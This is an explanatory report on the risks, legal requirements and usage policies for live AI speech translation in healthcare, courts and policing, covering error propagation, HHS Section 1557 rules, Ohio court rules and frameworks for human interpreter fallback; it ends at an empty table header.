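# Machine translation in high-stakes conversations: limiting its use, disclosing its limits and falling back on human interpreters

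## How live machine translation works and where it goes wrong

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software alone. Live speech translation does this during a spoken conversation, on phones, tablets and video calls, and companies often sell it as "AI interpreting". Hospitals, courts and public offices increasingly use it with people who do not share a language with the staff, in conversations where a mistake can injure someone or deprive them of a right. More than 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", according to census data cited in *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care* (Chen, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026).

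Language professionals use "translation" for writing and "interpreting" for speech. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, explains that the difference matters for safety because staff can prepare and correct a translated document in advance, while interpreting happens live and leaves no time for a person to review it. Software can do both, often with the same translation model.

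### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a doctor has prescribed a daily pill to prevent headaches, and the patient, who speaks Vietnamese, asks when to take it. The doctor answers into a phone, "Every morning, even if you don't have a headache." In many systems, the answer passes through a chain of separate programs, which engineers call a cascade. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which speech recognition turns the audio into text, a translation model translates the text, and speech synthesis turns the translation into audio.

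Noise can cause errors before any of those programs runs. If a door slams over the word "even" in "Every morning, even if you don't have a headache", the recorded instruction would have the patient skip the pill on days with a headache. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* documentation warns developers that strong background chatter or overlapping speakers can make the translation ambiguous. Both can occur in a consulting room when a child is crying and a relative is trying to help.

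Speech recognition then has to identify the words in the audio. *PiDA* (2026), a study of Vietnamese speech translation, found that most wrong words came from systematic confusions between similar sounds. Fillers and false starts also make speech harder to recognize. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) worked from recordings of real clinic visits and kept the physicians' hesitations ("it could be ah a cyst which I'll see") because an app would have to cope with them. Google DeepMind (2026) says its current live model can fail to detect the language correctly when speakers have non-native accents, when the languages are similar or when speakers switch rapidly between languages.

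A speech recognition model may transcribe every word correctly but leave out the punctuation, which translation models rely on heavily to find where sentences begin and end. *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT* (2026) describes this problem in a Nepali-to-English system. If a doctor asks "You don't have headaches?" and only a rising voice marks the question, the patient may hear a translated statement that they have no headaches.

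The translation stage of a cascade receives only the transcript, without the speaker's tone of voice or gestures. It can pick the wrong sense of a word, drop a qualifier or attach a negative to the wrong clause. In the study by Feinberg and colleagues, an app and human interpreters each translated the headache sentence, which came from one of the visits, and professional translators put the results back into English. One version came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning." A clinician judged that the change could confuse someone following medication instructions. The published example isn't labelled as the app's or an interpreter's, though the app made most of the study's clinically significant errors. In longer conversations, software may also translate the same term differently from one turn to the next and leave a patient unsure whether the doctor has named one illness or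 two.

Speech synthesis reads the translated text aloud. It can cause harm by mispronouncing a drug name or by using a voice that doesn't make clear who is speaking. Google DeepMind notes that its model can get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. Delay is another problem. *Evaluating LingualAI*, a test of a clinical translation app, measured an average of about 9.7 seconds from speech to translated speech, which is long enough for an anxious patient to start talking again.

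### How an early error travels

When a mistake passes from one stage to the next, researchers call it error propagation. *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, gives an example. The recognition software replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounds like it. The question-answering model correctly replied "fungus" when given an accurate transcript, but "heat" when given the faulty one. The later stage worked properly on a question that the transcript had changed. Across the benchmark, using automatic transcripts instead of accurate ones worsened the results on 11.9% of questions and improved them on 4.8%, so errors sometimes cancel out, but not often enough to rely on.

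A small calculation with invented numbers gives a feel for the effect. Suppose recognition is right on 95% of turns, translation is right on 95% of turns, and the two fail independently. The share of turns that come through intact is then

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%.

In a visit of 20 turns, that means about two damaged ones, and the chance that all 20 come through undamaged is about 13%. Real systems will not match these numbers, and the two stages probably don't fail independently. If both fail on the same difficult turns, such as mumbled ones, as many as 95% of turns could come through undamaged. But developers typically train translation models on clean text, and *PiDA* describes how the mismatch with messy transcripts makes matters worse, so a model that scores 95% on clean text may score lower in the pipeline.

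Both speech recognition and translation can introduce errors into live machine translation. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (Macháček, Züfle and Klejch, 2026) sorted the errors in 32 minutes of translated debate and conference talk, and found nearly as many that began with misrecognised speech as errors of translation alone. The sample was small and included no clinical or courtroom conversations, but the finding is consistent with a broader review, *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026). The review argues that acceptable performance at one stage does not guarantee a faithful result at the end, and that much of the research still tests the stages separately.

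### Systems that translate speech directly

Some newer systems translate speech directly into speech, instead of passing a transcript between programs as a cascade does. Misiunas and Ablavatski built one at Google that runs about two seconds behind the speaker, against four to five seconds for the cascades they compare it with. They trained it on pairs of recordings matched in time, which they made by transcribing real speech, machine-translating the transcripts and synthesising the translations. They used automatic filters to remove bad examples. The direct model was therefore trained on the output of a cascade, including any mistakes the filters missed.

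By June 2026 Google had put a successor into its Translate app for more than 70 languages. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a trade-off any such system faces between waiting for more context, which improves the translation, and speaking at once, which keeps pace with the conversation. How much this matters depends on grammar. Japanese usually puts the negative at the end of the sentence, so software that starts speaking English too early has to commit to a positive or negative statement before the speaker reaches the "not".

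Evidence is mixed on whether direct systems are more accurate than cascades. *PiDA* cites recent benchmarks in which cascades often match or beat direct systems, while *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a benchmark for Nigerian languages, found that the best direct systems beat the cascade. The quality of speech recognition in each language may explain some of the difference, since the accuracy of a cascade's transcript limits the accuracy of its translation. Direct systems also leave a literate speaker without a transcript to check, unless the developer supplies one separately.

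A live translation system may accept more languages than it speaks, so a single language count can mislead. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced a live translation model that accepts more than 70 languages but speaks only 13. A patient whose language is among the 70 but not the 13 could describe a symptom to the doctor but not hear the answer in that language.

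### Why speech is harder to protect than a document

At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, software drafts Spanish discharge instructions and the hospital's interpreters correct them before families receive them. According to Haynes, this cut the work from about two hours per discharge to between five and ten minutes. The arrangement depends on having time between drafting and delivery, which live conversation doesn't allow. An official at California's health and human services agency told Haynes, "there's no time for a human to check or fix it." *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that most of the evidence on AI in health communication concerns written text, which makes it a poor guide to live speech.

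The people in the conversation cannot easily check the translation themselves. A doctor who speaks no Vietnamese cannot judge the output, and her patient doesn't know what she originally said, so a fluent mistranslation sounds the same to him as an accurate translation. With a translated leaflet, he could at least ask a bilingual neighbour about it that evening. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, calls the problem a "confidence illusion" because the output sounds equally confident whether or not it is accurate. Developers can reduce the problem with methods such as scoring translations automatically and translating the output back for the speaker to check, but these methods also make mistakes.

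### Critical errors

Most translation errors, such as a wrong article or clumsy word order, are harmless and take the listener a moment to work out. A critical error is one that could change a decision, cause harm or deprive someone of a right.

Critical translation errors can take different forms. Haynes cites earlier research on discharge instructions in which software translated "take with food" as "eat it as food". In a hypothetical case from Lopez Vera, a patient uses an idiom to describe intermittent tightness in the chest, and the software translates it as "discomfort" when "pressure" would have been right. The clinician takes the symptom for something benign and delays further tests.

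The food example is more absurd, and may well be less dangerous for that reason, because someone told to eat a tablet as food has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong. Nobody would notice "discomfort", because it is an ordinary thing for a patient to say, and it directs the clinician's attention away from the heart. Macháček and colleagues include this difference in their definition. They count an error as critical only if it changes the meaning and the listener cannot correct it, and they class a garbled name or term as minor if a knowledgeable listener could work it out. That is sensible for a conference audience, but a listener in a clinic may be ill, frightened or unfamiliar with the medicine, so an error that an engineer would call recoverable can still be critical there.

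The harm a translation error does depends as much on the setting as on the words. Translating "pressure" as "discomfort" would do no harm in a conversation about a tight shoe. An error count is therefore a poor measure of danger without the conversations in which the errors occurred.

### What qualified interpreters do

A qualified interpreter meets a recognised standard of language skill, training and ethics for the setting in which they work. The job involves more than translating words. Feinberg and colleagues describe training in medical terminology, ethics and standard interpreting techniques, along with skill in handling ambiguity and clearing up misunderstandings. The NCIHC (2025), the US council on interpreting in health care, adds cultural understanding and ethical judgement.

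In practice, much of this requires stopping the conversation. An interpreter who misses the word "even" because a door slams can ask the doctor to repeat the sentence. In the chest-pain case, Lopez Vera expects a professional to ask what the patient means before translating the idiom. An interpreter can also notice that someone looks puzzled, or tell the doctor that the patient's "yes" sounded like politeness. A basic translation app outputs its highest-ranked translation and moves to the next turn.

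Interpreters also make mistakes. In the study by Feinberg and colleagues, the interpreters made some clinically significant errors, though far fewer than the app, and the Amharic interpreter made more than the others. They had completed four-week courses and none held national board certification, so "qualified" covers a range of skill. Feinberg and colleagues advise clinicians working with any interpreter to use teach-back, in which the patient repeats the instruction in their own words.

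### What happens without the software

The main reason to use live speech translation in a hospital is that a qualified interpreter often isn't immediately available. Contra Costa Health, a county system in California, has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities. Staff told Haynes that coverage is weakest overnight, that calls drop, and that emergency and maternity patients have arrived speaking languages that neither the county nor its telephone interpreting company could cover.

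*Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 meta-analysis, cites reported rates of professional interpreter use ranging from 0.3% in one Canadian emergency department to 45.4% in an American paediatric one. These are extremes from single departments, and they don't measure how many patients lacked language help, since a visit without an interpreter may have had a bilingual doctor. Still, the number of visits at stake is substantial. In the emergency department data used in *Gaps in Documenting Interpreter Service Utilization Among Emergency Department Clinicians*, patients who preferred a language other than English made 8,184 of 68,608 visits (11.9%).

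Boostlingo, a company that sells interpreting technology, surveyed 277 US clinicians and administrators in 2025. Nearly half of practices had treated someone without a needed qualified interpreter at least once in the past year, according to MultiLingual's *Boostlingo Releases Healthcare Interpreting Report 2025* (2025). That figure includes practices where this happened only once, and Boostlingo does not present the sample as representative. Written translations seem scarcer. In the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong cites research that found professionally translated care plans in under 30% of outpatient settings, and one study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received written discharge instructions in that language.

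The trend in the United States is better than these figures suggest. TechTarget's *ACA rule boosted medical interpreter access, health equity* reports an analysis of almost six million survey responses, which found that access to medical interpreters rose nearly threefold between 2011 and 2023. But the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2026), whose investigation covered hospitals and a federal food programme, found that language access was still inconsistent across programmes and communities.

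When no interpreter comes, relatives fill in, sometimes including children. Adriana Ochoa, who now supervises language services at a hospital in Arkansas, recalled in The Nation's Health that as a girl she worried she had missed a key word at her parents' appointments. In *Digital Translation Platform (Translatly) to Overcome Communication Barriers in Clinical Care*, German clinicians also described relying on families or on Google Translate. The paper's own remedy, a pool of 170 volunteers who were mostly medical students, completed 16 of the 39 requests it received.

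Other patients wait, or go without. Becker's Hospital Review's *What the new U.S. civil rights language access report means for healthcare* reports a study, cited by the Commission, in which hospitalised children whose parents had limited English were twice as likely to be harmed by their medical care as children whose parents were proficient in English. Language may not account for the whole difference, since families with limited English can also differ from others in income, insurance and other ways, but the figure hardly supports leaving things as they are.

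Cost also favors machine translation. Telephone interpreting costs roughly $2 to $5 a minute in the contracts Haynes asked about, while OpenAI charges developers 3.4 cents a minute for its translation model, not including the cost of building a medical product around it.

Khoong argues that studies should compare machine translation with what patients would otherwise get, which for written instructions is often only English. The same comparison applies to every restriction on live speech translation, and the result depends on the time of day and the language. Barring the software may mean a wait of a few minutes for a Spanish speaker who comes to a hospital with staff interpreters at ten in the morning. But if a patient arrives at three in the morning and no telephone interpreter covers their language, the same rule can leave them with a relative to interpret, or nobody. The software also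 tends to be weakest in languages with little training data, which are often the languages for which interpreters are hardest to find.

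## What the law and official guidance require

In the United States, the most important legal limits on machine translation come from civil rights law. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. It doesn't mention language, but a person's language often depends on where they or their family come from. The Supreme Court accepted this connection in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), a case about Chinese-speaking schoolchildren in San Francisco. A federally funded hospital that leaves a Vietnamese-speaking patient unable to understand the doctor may therefore be violating Title VI.

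Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, applies the same ban to health care. It also covers health programmes run by the federal government, insurance marketplaces and the health plans that qualify for them, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the detailed requirements in a 2024 rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024; 89 Fed. Reg. 37522). If any part of a hospital receives federal money, the rule covers all of the hospital's operations. HHS also decided to count Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' services, as federal assistance, so a small private practice can come under the rule just by treating Medicare patients.

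### The duty to offer an interpreter

The language requirements are in section 92.201 of the regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, cited here from the eCFR, the government's online edition, as in force in July 2026. A hospital must take "reasonable steps" to give each patient with limited English meaningful access to its services, and must do the same for companions, such as the parent of a sick child. Language help must be free, accurate and timely, and protect the patient's privacy and ability to make their own decisions. Whenever the rule requires interpreting, the hospital "must offer a qualified interpreter".

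Software does not meet the Section 1557 rule's definition of a qualified interpreter. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, describes a qualified interpreter as "someone" who has demonstrated proficiency in both languages and interprets accurately and impartially, "without changes, omissions, or additions", while preserving the speaker's tone. The interpreter must also follow accepted interpreter ethics, including confidentiality. Even if a developer could show that its product is as accurate as a person, it could not show that the product has professional ethics.

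The rule requires an interpreter only when interpreting is necessary for meaningful access, so a receptionist telling a visitor where the lifts are probably doesn't need one. When HHS judges whether a hospital complied, it must give "substantial weight" to the importance of the particular communication. When a commenter on the draft rule pointed out that a small rural provider would struggle to find an interpreter at midnight on a Saturday, HHS replied that it may also take location and timing into account.

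Hospitals are also required only to offer an interpreter. Patients may decline, and the regulation doesn't address whether a hospital may then use an app. It is much more specific about relatives. An accompanying adult may interpret at the patient's request only if the patient asks in private, with a qualified interpreter present, and the hospital documents the request. The adult must also agree, and the arrangement must be appropriate. A hospital that lets patients choose software would be sensible to take similar care, because a patient who has been shown only the app may not know that a free interpreter was available. Hospitals must in any case publish a notice of free language help in English and at least the 15 languages most common in their state among people with limited English.

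The rule requires telephone interpreting to use a connection "without lags or irregular pauses in communication". That standard doesn't formally apply to software, though the slower translation apps would have trouble meeting it.

### How the rule defines machine translation

The 2024 rule was the first under Section 1557 to address machine translation by name. HHS defines it as "automated translation, without the assistance of or review by a qualified human translator". The definition is limited to instant, "text-based" translation, "sometimes with an option for audio input or output".

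A hospital may use such a tool, but a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

- "the underlying text is critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of the patient;
- "accuracy is essential";
- the source material contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

These words fit a discharge leaflet much better than a conversation, because they refer to a text and source documents and require a translator, whom the rule defines by skill in written language. But HHS wrote in the preamble, the explanation it published with the rule, that the definition "covers speech as well as written communications". The preamble helps in interpreting a regulation but is not part of it.

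A cascade is arguably "text-based", because it translates a transcript. A direct speech-to-speech model may never produce a text, so its vendor could argue that the definition excludes it. The argument would gain the vendor little, because a hospital whose surgeon wants to explain an operation through the software must offer a qualified interpreter even if the machine translation clause doesn't apply. If the clause does apply, a qualified translator has to review the output, and a live conversation leaves no time for that.

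The clause sets no deadline for the review, but HHS discusses checking afterwards only as a concession for emergencies. A hospital that waited until the end of the week to have someone read the transcripts from an ordinary clinic would therefore be taking a risk.

Vendors also sell products with some human checking built in. A commenter warned HHS that companies might add human review that was too weak to serve the rule's purpose. HHS answered that the reviewer must be a qualified human translator whenever one of the three situations arises. A bilingual employee who looks over the output would not necessarily qualify, because the rule requires demonstrated proficiency in writing both languages. The Office for Civil Rights says an employee's own claim of proficiency is not enough.

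### What counts as "critical"

Section 92.201 does not define "critical", and HHS's explanations add little. The preamble mentions circumstances "critical to one's rights or benefits", which nearly repeats the regulation. The HHS Office for Civil Rights refers in its letter to "critical documents", then lists the same three situations as the regulation. The letter says that it does not bind the public. The hospital therefore has to decide for itself what is critical, and learns whether HHS agrees only if someone complains or HHS reviews its compliance.

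The other two situations probably cover more cases. Medical conversations are full of technical terms, and patients often describe pain in idioms. Accuracy can also be essential in a plainly worded message, such as "Come at nine on Tuesday and don't eat after midnight." A patient who misses the "don't" could arrive for surgery with a full stomach.

In one example from HHS's comment file, a state health department's website said in English that the COVID-19 vaccine "is not required", but the Spanish version said it "is not necessary", which sounds like medical advice rather than a statement about the law. The department later corrected the translation. A manager sorting web pages by topic might easily have classed that sentence as general information.

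For text that needs no human review, HHS recommends warning patients that the translation may contain errors. Some commenters had asked for more, including human review of every machine translation. Insurers and other providers argued that the technology could reduce costs in some cases. HHS settled on human review in the three situations and called this an appropriate balance.

### Emergencies

In an emergency that imminently threatens someone's safety or welfare, the regulation lets a hospital rely on an unqualified adult, or even a child, while it finds an interpreter. The interpreter who arrives must then confirm or supplement what the stand-in said. This exception covers people and does not mention software.

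In the preamble, HHS filled the gap with the example of an emergency medical technician treating a patient with limited English. If no other language help is available, it "may be reasonable" to use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified human translator must then check the translation "as soon as practicable".

That permission is narrow. It rests on the general duty to take reasonable steps and assumes that someone is already looking for an interpreter. A hospital that has arranged no overnight interpreting for a language common in its area would struggle to justify treating every night shift as an emergency. An app that deletes each sentence after speaking it would also leave the translator with nothing to check later.

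### What has changed since 2024

Executive Order 14224, which President Trump signed in March 2025, made English the official language of the United States. It also revoked a 2000 order that required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance on how recipients of federal funds should serve such people, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

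The Department of Justice went further in July with *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memo to all federal agencies. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reported that the memo encourages agencies to decide which services would work better in English alone, and to use AI where they do need translation. The department also suspended lep.gov, the federal website on language access, and promised new guidance within 180 days, by January 2026. Its *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page, dated 17 July 2025, carries only a notice that new guidance will replace the old materials.

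The executive order and memo address federal agencies. According to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, they do not change what recipients of federal funds, such as state and local health departments, have to do. A federal benefits office may therefore come under pressure to adopt machine translation, while a county hospital still has to offer interpreters and have a qualified translator review important documents.

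Section 1557's language requirements survived a court challenge to other parts of the rule. In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list section 92.201, which contains the language requirements, among the affected provisions, and it says the other provisions "remain in force". In June 2026, HHS announced that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against national-origin discrimination.

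Changes to the federal Title VI regulations may matter more in the long run. These regulations used to cover disparate impact, which occurs when a policy harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations in December 2025. HHS did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, notes that HHS skipped the usual public comment period. HHS will still investigate intentional discrimination and may use statistical disparities as evidence of it.

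Poor translation software is a typical disparate-impact problem. An administrator who buys a cheap app for every language probably doesn't intend to harm Amharic speakers, even if the app works far worse for them than for Spanish speakers. A complaint to HHS about the app's effects is now much harder to bring under Title VI alone.

Section 92.201 gives patients more protection because it imposes specific duties that apply regardless of the hospital's intent. But it still depends partly on Title VI. Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, and HHS wrote in 2024 that the language provisions rely on that ban. A hospital resisting enforcement could therefore argue that those provisions now go further than the law allows. No equivalent of section 92.201 applies to courts and police departments, so the change leaves the people they deal with less protected than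 patients.

### Courts and police

State courts can write their own rules, and Ohio's Supreme Court has done so. Court News Ohio reported that the court's May 2025 proposal would have allowed generative AI to translate websites and general information, but barred AI from translating legal forms and from interpreting proceedings where a person's rights were at stake.

The Supreme Court of Ohio adopted rules along those lines, which took effect on 13 November 2025, according to Court News Ohio's *Supreme Court Adopts Changes to Court Interpreter Rules*. A report from the court's advisory committee lists websites, chatbots, signs, court hours and office locations among the permitted uses. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Justices Allow Courts to Use AI for Some Interpretations* (2025), court officials may not use AI to translate "substantive legal writings", which include forms, orders and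 lists of probation conditions. They also may not use it to interpret "any substantive legal proceeding, case, or court function", and the ban extends to closed captions. The new provision was originally Rule 87 of the court's Rules of Superintendence, but its number may have changed because those rules were restructured from 1 July 2026, according to the court's *Administrative Actions* (2026).

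Ohio's rule is easier to apply than the federal health rule because it names kinds of document and proceeding. A clerk can tell that a probation order is off limits without first deciding whether it is "critical". The rule is also binding, unlike the list of acceptable uses from the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises courts. But the word "substantive" leaves some borderline cases unclear. A chatbot that gives a courthouse's opening hours is clearly allowed, while one that tells a tenant how long they have to answer an eviction notice comes close to legal advice.

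The court also faced a shortage of interpreters. WYSO (2025), an Ohio public radio station, reported that Spanish, Russian and Mandarin interpreters are fairly easy to find, but Uzbek and Bulgarian interpreters are not. For hearings, the court widened the pool of interpreters by adding new tiers of qualification and accepting more interpreters registered in other states. One proposed tier would let conditionally approved interpreters work in minor cases. Ohio evidently preferred a less qualified human interpreter to software in those cases.

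A mistranslated question can make a police search unlawful. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (D. Kan. 2018), a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, over a suspended vehicle registration. The trooper questioned him through Google Translate on the patrol car's laptop and eventually asked to search Cruz-Zamora's car. He appeared to agree, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

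The main question in the case was whether Cruz-Zamora had understood what he was agreeing to. Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which means "Can I look for the car?" Prosecutors had to show that the consent was clear, specific and freely and intelligently given. The court found that they had not, and excluded the drugs from evidence.

The prosecutors also invoked the good-faith exception, which can allow evidence to be used when an officer reasonably relied on something that turned out to be defective. The court rejected that argument too, holding that an officer could not reasonably rely on Google Translate to obtain consent to a search without a warrant, especially when more reliable ways of translating were available.

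One trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and translation software has improved a great deal since that traffic stop. But the prosecution still has to prove that the driver understood a question whose translation the officer couldn't check. The government lost its evidence in this case because of the mistake, so calling an interpreter is also in police departments' own interest.

### England and the European Union

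In England, the most direct statement on translation apps is in NHS England's 2018 guidance for those who commission interpreting in primary care. NHS England advises them to avoid automated online services such as Google Translate, because nobody can assure the quality of the result. This is stricter than the American rule, which accepts machine translation with qualified review, but as guidance it gives patients no specific right to enforce. The legal backing comes from general duties in the Equality Act 2010, which do not mention software. In 2025 NHS England added further guidance, an improvement framework for community language translation and interpreting services.

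The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems largely by their intended use. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to uses it lists as "high-risk". Translation is not listed in its own right, but the list includes some systems that help authorities examine asylum applications and some that help judges research and interpret facts and law. A translation tool could come under the strict rules if it formed part of such a system.

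The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, and its introductory recitals give the translation of initial documents as an example. Software that translates a birth certificate for an asylum file would probably be exempt. The Act doesn't settle whether live translation of the asylum interview is also exempt, but it is harder to call preparatory because the official may judge the applicant's credibility on the translated answers.

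A separate transparency rule requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A patient who hears a phone speak will usually realise that software is involved, but one who hears a natural-sounding synthetic voice on a video call might reasonably assume that a human interpreter has joined.

### Confidentiality

A hospital may have to reject a free consumer app on privacy grounds, even if its translations are perfect. Section 92.201 requires hospitals to protect the patient's privacy when they provide language help, and a qualified interpreter must keep what they hear confidential. To protect that privacy, the HHS Office for Civil Rights advises that hospitals should generally ask for a different interpreter if the patient and interpreter know each other.

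Most live translation apps send the conversation to a company's servers. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires a hospital to have a written contract with any company that processes patients' health information on its behalf. This contract, called a business associate agreement, limits how the company may use the information and requires the company to protect it. Someone who downloads a free app normally accepts the company's standard terms instead. If a nurse uses such an app to ask a patient about HIV medication, the hospital may have disclosed that information unlawfully, even if the translation was accurate. European data protection law also requires a contract when a company processes personal data on an organisation's behalf, and it gives health data extra protection.

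The same translation model can therefore be lawful in one product and unlawful in another. A hospital might pay for a version that comes with the necessary contract and get translations no better than the free app's. Software that runs entirely on the device doesn't send the conversation to the company, but it may still save a history on the nurse's own phone.

Deleting each conversation immediately protects the patient's privacy but prevents the later review that HHS expects after an emergency. A hospital that keeps transcripts for that review has to decide who may read these sensitive records and how long to keep them, and its contract with the vendor has to cover any copies on the vendor's servers.

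## Choosing which conversations the system may handle

US health regulations leave each hospital to decide which communications are "critical", and most guidance for courts is only advisory. An institution that wants to use live speech translation therefore needs its own list of the conversations, users and languages for which the system may be used. Many institutions have skipped this step. Do Carmo and Herbert (2025) collected responses from 187 NHS bodies for *Translation in the NHS* and found that trusts mostly used machine translation with no formal policy, risk assessment or training. NHS England now wants national guidance on when AI translation is appropriate and when staff should use something else, according to Practice Business' *NHS Urges Caution Over AI Translation Use*.

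Many lists allow "low-risk" conversations, but that term doesn't help a clerk decide whether a particular conversation qualifies. The SAFE AI Task Force, founded by people from the interpreting field, has published a toolkit with a five-point scale from "no risk" to "high risk". Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* reports that the task force deliberately left "low risk" undefined so that each organisation could judge its own circumstances. Whoever writes the list therefore needs more specific questions to decide which conversations to allow.

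### Four questions to ask about a conversation

To judge how much harm an error could do, it's better to imagine the worst plausible mistranslation than to rely on the conversation's topic. *Machine Translation*, a guide from the National Center for State Courts (Spulak, 2025), gives the example of two visitors who want directions, one to the bathroom and the other to the place to file court papers. Sending the first to the wrong bathroom wastes a few minutes, but sending the second to the wrong filing counter could make them miss a deadline.

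One consideration is whether anyone would notice a translation error in time to correct it. In *Translate*, a book about machine translation in public services, Vieira (2026) describes a physiotherapist who used it to ask patients to breathe deeply, cough or lift a leg. If a patient lifts an arm instead, the physiotherapist sees the mistake at once. Vieira adds that patients may copy a movement without knowing what it's for, so a correct response doesn't prove that they understood, let alone agreed.

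Sometimes people notice that something is wrong but can't tell what. Staff from the National Center watched a court pilot in which the software kept translating "court" as a sports court. The visitors were confused, and the court's employees couldn't see why because they didn't speak the language. Other errors are discovered too late. If the clerk says "Tuesday" and the patient hears "Thursday", the patient will miss the appointment before learning of the mistake. Almost every list of safe uses includes scheduling, but it's much safer if the patient also leaves with the date in writing.

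Whether a conversation is suitable for machine translation depends partly on how predictable the replies are. Staff can plan what they will say, and some products supply prepared phrases for it, but they can't plan what the other person will say. "What is your date of birth?" has a narrow range of answers. "How are you feeling?" is just as easy to translate, but the answer could be anything from "fine" to a description of a stroke. A list of permitted conversations based on what staff intend to say will therefore underestimate the risk.

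Whether the system should handle a conversation depends partly on how soon a human interpreter could join. If one can join by telephone within a minute, there is little reason to use software for anything serious. A long wait makes errors harder to repair, but it also makes refusing to use the software more harmful. According to Scripps' *Language Services* (2025), the policy of a Californian hospital group, arranging help for a patient who speaks an uncommon dialect may take 24 hours or more.

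Averaging the answers would be a mistake. A conversation about consent to surgery may be calm and fairly predictable, with an interpreter nearby, but it still doesn't belong on the list, because an error could lead someone to accept an operation they didn't want. The Coalition for Health AI, a US group that publishes guidance for health systems, took a similar approach in a risk tool it released in June 2026. *CHAI's Risk Categorization Tool (v3) Scores AI on 19 Named Risk Modifiers* (Heldenberg, 2026) explains that reviewers rate each of 19 factors, including the consequences of failure and the time available to react, as low, medium or high. The tool produces no overall score, and even one high rating should prompt a closer review.

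Heldenberg runs No Barrier, which sells AI interpreting, so this is a vendor's account of the tool. The coalition's worked example, a scheduling chatbot, gets mostly low ratings, partly because a human confirms each appointment. That safeguard is weaker for translation software, because a clerk who doesn't speak the patient's language would have to confirm the appointment through the same software that may have got it wrong.

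Under the SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024), staff first ask whether the encounter is low-risk, and if it isn't, they use a human interpreter. In a low-risk encounter, they may use AI for simple content. For complex content, they use AI with human oversight if the system can handle it, and a human interpreter if it can't. Asking about risk first is sensible because it prevents a vendor's accuracy figures from justifying use in a conversation where a single error could be disastrous. But the steps don't include checking whether an interpreter is available, so they could direct a nurse to use one at three in the morning when there is none.

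### Stakes and reliance

Vieira places uses of machine translation on a grid according to their stakes and how heavily people rely on the software to understand each other. Reliance is low when people share some of a language or can communicate in other ways. The grid draws partly on a 2024 survey of 2,520 UK professionals in health care, social care, the emergency services, law and policing, of whom 828 had used machine translation at work.

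Vieira sees benefits in machine translation when the stakes are low, even where people depend on it completely, as when a patient asks what time lunch is. Nobody would have booked an interpreter for that question, so without the software the conversation might not have happened.

Machine translation is most problematic when people rely on it heavily and the stakes are high. Vieira's examples include a traffic officer who uses an app despite having a professionally translated consent form in the car. Vieira accepts that emergencies push people into such heavy reliance, but argues that institutions should treat it as a way of coping, never as a strategy.

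Machine translation can be safer in high-stakes conversations when people rely on it little, for example when bilingual staff check the output. But Vieira also includes in this category social workers who doubted an interpreter's ability and used software as a second opinion. Vieira calls that use precarious because the software is unlikely to be more reliable than a qualified professional.

The grid is useful because an institution can often reduce reliance on the translation even when it can't change the stakes. One cardiac physiologist in Vieira's survey used Google Translate to explain a 24-hour heart monitor. The device itself, a picture of where the electrodes go and a demonstration each give the patient a chance to catch a bad translation. A list of permitted uses can require this kind of support, for example by allowing "appointment times, with the date and time written in figures"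 rather than just "appointment times".

Vieira also asks how often the institution will reuse the same words. Hospitals reuse the same consent forms and have plenty of time to prepare them, so a professional can translate each form once, and there is hardly ever a good reason to run one through an app at the bedside.

The grid doesn't settle borderline cases. Both axes are continuous, Vieira gives no cut-off points, and a conversation can move from one part of the grid to another partway through.

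### What existing lists allow

Several organisations have published or described their own lists. Word360, a British interpreting company, launched the Wondaa app for NHS staff in April 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *Word360 launches Wondaa AI interpreter app for NHS*). LanguageLine, one of the largest American interpreting companies, sorts calls by complexity. Haynes describes two newer vendors, Opalite and No Barrier, and proposes a hypothetical framework for policymakers.

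| List | Software may handle | Software with a human checking or ready to step in | Human interpreter only |
|---|---|---|---|
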